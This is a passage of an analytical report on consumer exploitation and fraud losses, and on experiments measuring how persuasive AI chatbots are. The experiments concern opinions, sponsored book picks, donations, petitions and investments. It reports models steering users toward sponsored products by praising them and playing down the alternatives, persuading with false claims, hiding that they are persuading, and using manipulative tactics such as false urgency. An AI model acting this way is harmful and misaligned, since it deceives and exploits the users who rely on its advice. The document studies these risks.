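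This works only while the extras are easy to avoid. If bringing snacks were £25 worth of trouble instead of £5, the informed guest would choose the honest hotel. Competition also forces the hotels to return their minibar profits to guests through cheaper rooms. Forgetful guests pay £20 more than their stay costs to provide, and careful guests pay £20 less. A market can be full of exploited customers without any seller making unusual profits, so low profits are weak evidence that people are choosing well.

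Customers can also be exploited when they misjudge the product itself. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) models people who look at one previous buyer of a lottery and buy it too if that person did well.

A seller can design a bad bet for people who judge it by asking a single previous buyer. Suppose the bet wins £1 nine times in ten and loses £20 otherwise. Buyers lose £1.10 on average, but 90% of the time the previous buyer will report a win. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit people who choose this way through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. This doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv's result, because their consumers may be wrong about their own future behaviour, whereas these buyers are wrong about the odds. A rival who offered slightly better odds might not attract many of them, because they don't look at the odds.

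### How much fraudsters take

Investment fraud often relies on a similar mistake about what is for sale, but the seller lies about it. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress from the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. About half, $7.9 billion, went to investment scams. Another $3.5 billion went to impostors, who typically claim to be from a bank, another business or the government.

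The FBI's figure for 2025 is higher. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from internet crime, including more than $17.7 billion from fraud. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, points out that the two agencies' figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The government has no agreed total across its agencies. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, has recommended producing one, but the FBI disagreed.

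Most fraud victims never report their losses, and the exact share is unknown. The FTC (2025) estimated the true cost of fraud in 2024 at between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion. Both figures draw on a study that checked customer lists from nine fraud cases to see how many people had complained. About 2% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

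The upper estimate applies those two rates to everyone. The lower one assumes that everybody who lost $10,000 or more reported it. Almost all of the gap between the estimates depends on how often people who lose that much report it, and there is little evidence on this because none of the nine cases had an average loss that large. Complete reporting is implausible, since some people will be too ashamed to tell anyone. But the upper estimate implies that about 14 of every 15 people who lost that much did not report it, which also seems doubtful.

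American households spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so the upper estimate is about 1% of consumer spending and the lower one is less than 0.2%. That is tolerable as an average, but the losses are very uneven. Of the people who reported losing money in 2024, the 13% who lost $10,000 or more accounted for 93% of the money lost.

The pattern is similar among older people. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives the FTC's estimate of their true losses as $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion. *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025* (IBTimes UK, 2026) says that 6% of the older people who reported a loss had lost $100,000 or more, and that this group accounted for 70% of the money reported lost. Reports of losses that large rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025. The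 figures don't show how much AI contributed to that rise.

Many people spot a fraud before they pay. About 74% of the fraud reports that older Americans filed in 2024 mentioned no loss. This share doesn't measure how many people resist fraud, because people choose whether to file a report. The FTC says older adults may be better at avoiding losses, more willing to report failed attempts, or both.

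People who fall for a fraud can lose almost everything. In one common version, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and persuades them to move their savings to "protect" them. The losses are "often limited only by their available funds," according to the FTC (2026). Consistent preferences would not prevent this, because someone who believes that a thief is emptying their account has a good reason to move the money. Fraud figures are therefore better evidence of how well people can detect lies than of how inconsistently they choose.

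### How strong are nudges and obstructive websites?

Sellers can steer people's choices without lying outright. Some websites use dark patterns, which make it easy to say yes and tedious to say no. In 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested several of these by offering American adults a dubious identity-protection service. When the screen gave a plain choice, about 11% accepted. Mild dark patterns, such as a button that labelled acceptance as the recommended option, raised this to about 26%. Aggressive ones, which made people go through several more screens before they could refuse, raised it to about 42%.

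The aggressive versions made people angry, which would worry a company that wanted repeat business. The mild versions produced no such backlash, and they worked particularly well on people with less education. A much higher price barely changed how many people accepted. But nobody had to pay, so the experiment measured sign-ups rather than lost money, and some people would presumably have cancelled when the first bill arrived.

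Attempts to influence people don't usually have such large effects. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges published in academic journals with those run by two American nudge units, teams that test ways to change behaviour for government agencies. The published nudges raised the share of people doing what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The nudge units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, raised it by an average of 1.4 points.

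The nudge units' figure is more trustworthy because DellaVigna and Linos had access to all of the units' trials, including those that failed. Journals prefer striking results, and a small study usually needs a large effect to produce one. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the two figures. Much of the rest comes from differences in the two groups' goals and methods.

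Researchers have also disagreed about how much selective publication distorts the wider literature on nudging. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies in 2022 and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is fairly large for this kind of research. They noted signs of publication bias but thought that nudges worked overall. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a stronger correction for missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't. The correction relies on estimates of unpublished results, so 0.04 is itself uncertain. The nudge units' trials, which don't need the correction, also point to small effects.

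Still, a determined seller could achieve more than 1.4 points. The nudge units mostly sent letters, emails and text messages, which people can easily ignore. They rarely changed what happened to people who did nothing, and they weren't trying to hide information or wear anyone down. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse were among the most effective dark patterns. A company that uses those methods can expect a larger effect than a government agency gets from a reminder, though it also takes on more legal risk.

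### What a sales pitch has to earn

A small effect is worth pursuing if it earns more than it costs to produce. Suppose a seller makes £100 whenever a customer accepts an offer, and a pitch raises the chance of that by 5 percentage points. The pitch is worth £5 on average. If it takes half an hour of a salesperson's time at a cost of £10, the seller loses an average of £5 per attempt. If a chatbot can do the same job for 10p, the seller makes an average of £4.90.

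These numbers are only illustrative, but the chatbot stays profitable even if it is much less persuasive than the salesperson:

| Effect of the pitch | Average gain | After £10 of labour | After 10p for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | £10.00 | £0.00 | £9.90 |
| 5 points | £5.00 | −£5.00 | £4.90 |
| 1.4 points | £1.40 | −£8.60 | £1.30 |
| 0.1 points | £0.10 | −£9.90 | £0.00 |

At these prices, the salesperson breaks even at 10 points and the chatbot at a tenth of a point. An effect as small as the nudge units' average would not cover the cost of half an hour of labour, but it would return 14 times the cost of the chatbot.

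The same calculation may help explain why reported fraud losses are so uneven. If a victim has £20,000, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth £200, which pays for ten hours of work at the same wage. If the victim has £200, it is worth £2, which hardly justifies a phone call. If conversation became almost free, fraudsters could profitably put as much effort into victims with little money as they now put into richer ones. People who have so far been safe because they weren't worth the trouble would lose that protection.

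This is the best reason to think that current losses could be a poor guide to how exploitable people are. A serious objection is that sending an email or placing an automated call has cost almost nothing for decades, and most people still have their savings. Cheap messages tend to be weak because they can't answer a question or respond to a doubt, and people have learned to ignore them. So a chatbot's low price matters only if the chatbot also keeps some of the persuasive effect of a real conversation.

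The sum also assumes that the customer is listening, but a person who receives fifty pitches a day won't listen to most of them. If every seller had a cheap chatbot, each pitch would probably work less well than the first one did. The sum also requires the £100 to be what remains after refunds, complaints and any fines. For some offers, those costs could matter more than the salesperson's wages did.

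### Which limits would AI remove?

The cost of labour is the limit that AI most clearly weakens, but sellers are also limited by how little they know about each customer. The gym could profit from a mistake that most of its members shared, but a seller who wants to exploit a less common weakness has to find out who has it. A good salesperson does this by asking questions and watching how the customer reacts, which takes time. A chatbot can ask everyone the same questions and keep the answers, which could also help a seller set a different price for each person. It would still have to draw the right conclusions from the answers.

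Competition still protects people, but only against what they can see and compare. Customers would still leave a seller whose prices were openly higher than everyone else's, even if AI made that seller better at conversation. But cheap AI wouldn't by itself give an honest hotel a reason to advertise the price of its rivals' minibars. The outcome is likely to be worst where a customer talks to only one seller and can't easily check the price, as in the single-trader example.

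The law also protects buyers, though the FTC notes that pursuing fraudsters abroad is difficult and expensive and that civil penalties won't always deter someone willing to commit crimes. Like reputation, the law mainly restrains sellers who can be found, so a cheap and persuasive chatbot would be most dangerous when used by sellers who can't be found.

Finally, customers can walk away however good the pitch is, but this protects them only if they do it. The gym's monthly members could cancel in person or by sending a note, yet on average more than two full months passed between their last visit and the end of their membership.

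## How persuasive is AI compared with skilled people?

How much a seller could gain from a cheap chatbot depends on how persuasive it is. In the hardest test so far, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups of people in three experiments on political opinions. AI was more persuasive than every group, including world-champion debaters, and in a fourth study it raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did. The opinion experiments show how well AI can change people's beliefs during a conversation, which is part of what an exploitative seller would need, but they didn't measure what anyone bought or lost.

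### Earlier contests were closer

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. GPT-4 had no clear lead over human opponents unless it received personal details about the participant, such as age and politics. The details may not have made the difference, because the gap between GPT-4 with and without them was no longer statistically significant after Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error in *Author Correction*.

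Nobody in those debates was paid for winning. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which quiz takers earned money for correct answers to two-option questions, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers picked the answer the persuaders argued for. That answer was wrong on about half of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got quiz takers to pick its answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.

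People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did, a drop about twice as large. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was clearly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers.

None of these human persuaders had any special skill. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in 100 formal debates with 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters judged it the winner 51.2% of the time, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters.

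### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and gave the human persuaders more help. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. The researchers then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. After exchanging typed messages for a median of 14 minutes, participants rated their agreement again.

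The researchers told the AI to persuade people by giving them information. They chose this strategy because it had worked best in an earlier project that tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*).

The human persuaders came from four groups:

- **Random laypeople** were ordinary workers from an online research site. The best tenth of them won £10 each.
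- **Tournament winners** came from the same site. In a four-round contest beforehand, 1,154 people tried to persuade strangers, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI.
- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.
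- **Professional canvassers** worked for a British fundraising firm. They typically had about 10,000 conversations behind them and received the issues a week in advance.

The last three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8 per conversation, based on how close they came to the AI's results.

| Persuaders | Number | Basic pay per hour | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
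|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with people. These figures may be higher than for a typical policy, because the debaters had picked positions they expected to argue persuasively. That choice should have helped the debaters at least as much as the AI.

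The researchers found no sign that the group average hid a few people who were more persuasive than the AI. In the first two studies, the highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The researchers had adjusted each person's score towards the group average, to allow for luck in a small number of conversations. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

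If superhuman persuasion means persuading better than the best humans, this result comes close for typed conversation between strangers. But the researchers didn't test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and they note that people may do better by voice, face to face, or with someone who already trusts them. A salesperson may rely on noticing a customer's hesitation, which is harder in typed conversation.

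### Long, fast replies

To help the debaters catch up, the researchers next gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place.

The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Before coaching, they had trailed by 6.0 on the same kind of comparison, which uses only the AI conversations from the same study. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over all three studies.)

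Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made one version of the AI wait about as long as a debater and write messages about as short, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

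Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text persuades people because it carries more information. They counted checkable factual claims, such as statistics or statements about what a law does. The normal AI made about 37 per conversation, and the handicapped one about 12. Participants also rated the handicapped AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

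The experiments can't distinguish between three possible explanations for why more claims persuade people better. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it.

The number of claims also can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, from about three to fewer than five. The handicapped AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and kept people talking for more turns, but it was no more persuasive. So the debaters got more persuasion out of each claim, perhaps because they chose better ones, but they couldn't type enough of them. The handicap changed both speed and length, so we can't tell which mattered more.

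Still, the idea that volume matters fits the earlier studies fairly well. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. It wrote less than its human opponents and wasn't clearly more persuasive. In the quiz, Claude wrote about five times as many words as human persuaders. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that Claude succeeded because it used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally". That doesn't explain the later results, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI used fewer such words than people did.

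Some of the humans' disadvantage came from the rules of the experiment. To keep out AI-generated text, the website blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real sales team could paste in prepared answers, or have an AI write the messages and a person send them. Companies that do this might close much of the gap, but their customers would then face as much argument from a person as from an AI.

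### The claims don't have to be true

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims alone. Participants also seemed unable to tell the difference, since the share of false claims had almost no relationship with whether they felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Persuading people with facts may therefore be less rational than it sounds, even though people can examine facts for themselves.

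The pace probably contributes to this. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds for each, and the participant also has to read the rest of the message and write a reply. The participant could examine any one claim but doesn't have time to examine them all.

Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. An operator who doesn't care about accuracy could apparently let a model make things up without losing much persuasive power, at least until someone checks its claims.

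### Persuasion without instructions

In the experiments so far, the researchers told the AI to persuade people. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined what chatbots do without that instruction. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using requests for information or advice from Reddit on subjects including marketing, politics and mental health. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then searched all the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies that chatbots gave without being told to persuade, and in 63.4% of the most popular human answers to the same Reddit posts.

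This result is less alarming than it sounds because the techniques include logical appeals and encouragement, so an adviser who gives a reason for their advice counts as using one. The users were also simulated, so the audit counts techniques without measuring whether anyone changed their mind. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message containing a persuasive technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

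Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies and 22.6% of the human answers, so chatbots already tend to argue from information, as the most successful persuaders in the experiments did. When the researchers told the chatbots to be persuasive, they used logical appeals even more often, and the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect on the question fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7%. If an operator gave a chatbot the same instruction, users might not notice that this encouragement was missing.

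### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months, typically ten, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again.

| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) |

The AI kept about 14% of its effect, or 1.9 points. That estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3, but it suggests that participants hadn't simply been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. There was no sign that the AI's influence faded faster than a person's, which might have been expected because its long messages left people less time to think.

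This decay matters more the longer the influencer has to wait for the result. A campaign that talks to a voter in January will have lost most of its effect by November. But a brief change of opinion is enough for a seller who can take payment before the conversation ends, or for a fraudster who claims that someone is emptying your account and wants the transfer within the hour.

### Are people harder to persuade outside experiments?

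There are good reasons to doubt that a 13-point effect would carry over to ordinary life. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that nearly all mass persuasion fails, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers, because people are good at judging whom to trust. According to Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, he thinks people reject messages that don't fit their existing views or plans unless they have the right cues to accept them.

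The new experiments only partly fit Mercier's view. Nearly half of the people who had opposed a policy came to support it after talking with an AI, a high rate for an unwelcome message. Mercier could reply that a long list of relevant factual claims is a good sign that a message is reliable. It is harder to explain why participants couldn't spot the false claims, though they had little to lose by being wrong about a policy they had agreed to discuss for a survey.

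The quiz, where mistakes cost money, gives more support to Mercier. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of psychological research, similarly reports that people often become suspicious of a persuader's motives once they recognise a persuasive tactic. People can evidently learn to distrust an AI, but only after they catch it misleading them, and by then a seller may already have made the only sale it needs.

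Evidence from elections is a more serious challenge. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, all on real American campaigns. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and doorstep visits have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Their estimate for television and online advertising is also zero, though based on less evidence. Rival campaigns can't have cancelled out the effects, because they didn't know which voters the researchers had randomly chosen for contact.

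Kalla and Broockman think that by election day most voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and that most of them decide based on party labels. Campaigns do persuade people when there are no party labels, as in primaries and ballot measures. They can also persuade people months before a general election, but that effect fades before the vote.

The ten British policies resemble ballot measures more than candidates, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. AI may also affect people's choice of candidate. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites experiments in which talking with an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between candidates more than video ads typically do. These were also experiments, so they don't show what would happen to votes in a real campaign.

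The canvassers' results show roughly how much an experiment inflates persuasion. Canvassing seems to have no effect on which candidate people choose in a typical general election, yet the canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment moved opinions by 6.9 points in a typed chat. They worked in a different country and on a different kind of question, but part of the difference is probably because participants were paid to listen and gave their opinions straight afterwards. If so, the same conditions helped the AI. It could be nearly twice as persuasive as a canvasser in both experiments and real campaigns and still change very few votes.

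Kalla and Broockman also describe an exception that could matter more as conversation gets cheaper. Early in the 2016 campaign, a canvassing organisation ran experiments to find out which kinds of voters its message moved, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report in a 2017 research brief that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual methods of choosing whom to visit. It worked only in some elections, and only an organisation with a lot of money and expertise could do it. A chatbot could hold the test conversations for much less money, although someone would still have to find voters willing to talk to it.

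The biggest limit may be people's willingness to have the conversation. The participants had signed up for a study and were paid about £12 an hour, and few people would listen to a stranger's sales pitch for 14 minutes unpaid. If one person in a hundred who received an unsolicited message stayed for the whole conversation, and the AI moved that person by 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be about 0.13 points. After several months it would be about 0.02. People who ignore messages from strangers are therefore nearly fully protected from this kind of persuasion, however persuasive the AI is.

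But people don't ignore a chatbot they opened themselves. Someone who asks it which pension to choose has already decided to read the answer, and may keep asking questions for a quarter of an hour. A campaign or a fraudster would have to get that attention, whereas the company that runs the chatbot already has it.

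## Can AI conversation get people to part with money or pick what a seller wants?

A company that runs a chatbot can use its users' attention to sell things, and several recent experiments measure how well that might work. AI can strongly influence which of several cheap, similar products people pick. It can also talk people into giving away part of a small bonus, and in one experiment it did this much better than professional fundraisers. But none of these experiments put more than about £4 at stake, and in some the AI made no clear difference once people had to give up money.

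### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment most like a real shop. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from 5,495 Kindle titles and told them they would receive it afterwards. Without telling the participants, they randomly picked a fifth of the books as sponsored products, which the shop would promote.

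Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others told a chatbot what they wanted to read, and it searched the catalogue and showed them its suggestions. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and its instructions varied:

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
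| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

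People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting those books first had very little effect on the search page and not much more in the chat. A chatbot told to persuade, however, won over about half of the people who would have picked an unsponsored book on the search page. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The share of participants choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The labelled version also ran two weeks later with new participants. The samples were small enough that the true reduction could be about twice as large, but even that would leave nearly half of the participants choosing sponsored books.

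Only 22.3% of people who talked to the unlabelled persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias, but about 80% of the books those people named were the right ones. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim lowered the share who said they noticed bias to 14.6%, though it also made the chatbot much less persuasive.

The chatbot promoted sponsored books partly by presenting the others less favorably. It wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and almost always praised it more warmly. It was also much more likely to add caveats to unsponsored books or describe them flatly. These two habits were the best predictors that someone would pick a sponsored book, better than tailoring the pitch to the reader. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices.

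Outright false claims were rare, so this comes close to the chatbot that says only true things but chooses which ones to say. A customer can check praise for a book against its reviews, but a dull description of another book gives them nothing to check and no reason to look further.

### What did the steered customers lose?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions of the shop. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people who had been pushed into books they didn't want should have been more likely to take the cash.

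I think the result is better evidence that most participants didn't care much about any of the books. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. So the chatbot was mostly moving people between books they valued at less than a dollar, and choices like that are easy to change.

The design also limited how bad the advice could be. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random from the search results, so on average these books matched the customer's request about as well as the rest. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is worse or more expensive. The participants weren't paying for their books, so the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted the chatbot's recommendation of a more expensive one.

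The best evidence of a loss came after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasive version, compared with 3.2 for the neutral chatbot and 1.2 for the search page, which could be chance. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book the chatbot promoted or played down changed their mind once they knew which books were sponsored.

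This looks like value extraction, but the loss is at most about five cents per customer, because none of these people can have lost more than the dollar they had turned down. This estimate leaves out anyone who would have preferred a different book, and it may include people who still liked the book but were annoyed because the researchers had just told them the experiment was about manipulation.

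### What would an advertiser pay for?

Companies have a financial reason to try this, since AI models are expensive to run and, as Salvi and colleagues note, usage is growing faster than revenue. Major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, although the industry had earlier called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". According to figures Salvi and colleagues cite, between 30% and 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23% bought something with AI's help in December 2025.

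The book experiment suggests which kind of advertising would be worth the most. Suppose publishers pay a chatbot's operator $1 whenever a customer picks a sponsored book. For every 100 customers, the operator would earn:

- $27 by listing sponsored books first
- $61 by having the chatbot argue for them
- $56 by having it argue for them with a warning and labels
- $41 by having it argue for them subtly

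The operator would gain far more by selling the chatbot's advice than by selling the top place in a list, and would lose more by hiding the persuasion than by labelling it. An operator that has to label its adverts therefore has much to gain from making them persuasive but little from making them subtle.

People may trust a chatbot less, though, when they find out that its answers contain adverts. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that had no adverts, or one that put personalised adverts in its answers, with or without labels. People struggled to spot the adverts and rated the answers more highly when the adverts were unlabelled. Once they learned about the adverts, they found the practice manipulative and the chatbot less trustworthy. An operator that wants customers to return has to weigh that reaction against the extra sales.

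A model could in principle refuse to favour a sponsor over the customer, but none of the five models in the book experiment resisted much. When the shop labelled sponsored books, some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Promoting one decent novel over another is a mild conflict of interest. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington have studied how models handle a more serious one, in which the sponsor offers payday loans and following its wishes could cost a customer far more than the price of a book. Such tests can measure what a chatbot would recommend, but not how many borrowers would accept.

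### Giving away a pound

Choosing a free book costs nothing, so donation experiments better test whether AI can get people to part with money. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one after their opinion experiments. Each of 2,888 people had a typed conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6, some with one of 18 professional canvassers, and some with an AI about an unrelated subject.

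The canvassers had a strong incentive to do well, with the same pay and prizes as in the opinion experiment, and their firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give people concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

| | Extra donation, compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p |

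The share of people who gave something was six percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. Even if each of those extra donors had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6p of the AI's lead of nearly 15p, so most of the lead came from larger gifts. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so typing to a machine doesn't seem to have put them off.

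The experiment is weaker evidence of how well the canvassers do their normal job. Their firm's 22,583 donors had given about £36.50 each on average, but participants in the experiment could give at most £1, so it couldn't measure a canvasser's skill at getting large gifts.

These conversations would also be a very poor way to raise money. Half lasted ten minutes or more, and ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23. The AI costs much less, but the researchers also paid participants about £2 for ten minutes. A charity that had to do the same would spend over nine times what the conversation raised, so it would need people willing to talk to its chatbot for free.

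About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked them again to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second donation. This result is discouraging for a charity that wants regular donors, though it would still have the first donation.

These results show that AI can steer people into giving money away, but not that the donors were worse off. Many people are glad to have given to a children's charity, and the lack of an effect months later isn't evidence of regret. The researchers didn't test a dishonest appeal, which might raise just as much money and would clearly leave the donors worse off.

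### When AI only writes the appeal

The AI's advantage nearly disappears when people read a short message instead of having a conversation. In Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, participants read six social media posts from cancer charities, three written by people and three by GPT-4.5. They could keep a bonus of $0.10 or divide it among the charities. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 658 people and then with 642.

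In the first experiment, the human writers had academic training in behavioural science. A typical AI post received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for a human one. In the second, the human writers were ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes, and the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. The differences are statistically significant but amount to between a seventh and a third of a cent per post.

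Every post was limited to 280 characters, so the AI couldn't win by writing more, as it did in the opinion experiments. It also couldn't answer questions. The charities were competing for the same ten cents, so although AI posts won a slightly larger share of the donations, the result doesn't show that they made people more generous overall. If this is typical, a charity or shop that uses AI only to write its adverts will gain much less than one that uses it to talk to customers.

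### Changing minds and getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that we can't use the many experiments on opinions to predict what people will do. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A participant counted as signing only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the campaign.

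The conversations lasted about seven minutes. They raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something else. In the first experiment, people also gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, though the AI's instructions were to get a signature and not a donation.

The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, which used different models and instructions. The versions that changed people's opinions of the petition most were no better than the others at getting signatures. The second experiment compared eight persuasive strategies and again found no correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they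 would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Eight strategies, or even 15 versions, are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which would make any link harder to see. So opinions may still matter somewhat. But an AI that moves opinions by 13 points won't necessarily raise sales by 13 points, and the best AI for changing opinions may not be the best for selling.

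The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it won signatures mainly from those who did. So it often got people to do something they already approved of, which may be easier than making them want something new. This could help sellers, since someone who has been meaning to buy a new phone only needs a reason to order a particular one tonight.

### Investing a bonus

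Google DeepMind's study of manipulation included an investing experiment in which the advice could, at least in principle, leave someone poorer. The experiment had 3,309 of the study's 10,101 participants and ran in the US, the UK and India. Akbulut and colleagues told participants they were testing an investment platform and asked them to divide an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US version, between a steady fund and a risky one.

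Some participants then talked to an AI that argued for one of the funds. The researchers told one version of the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, and another to argue for the fund without deceiving anyone. The remaining participants read cards that favoured one fund. Everyone then made a final division. They then learned they had a bonus, $1 in the US and £1 in the UK, which they could keep or invest according to the division they had just chosen.

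| | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Slanted cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund, if they had preferred the other one | 65% | 62% | 35% |
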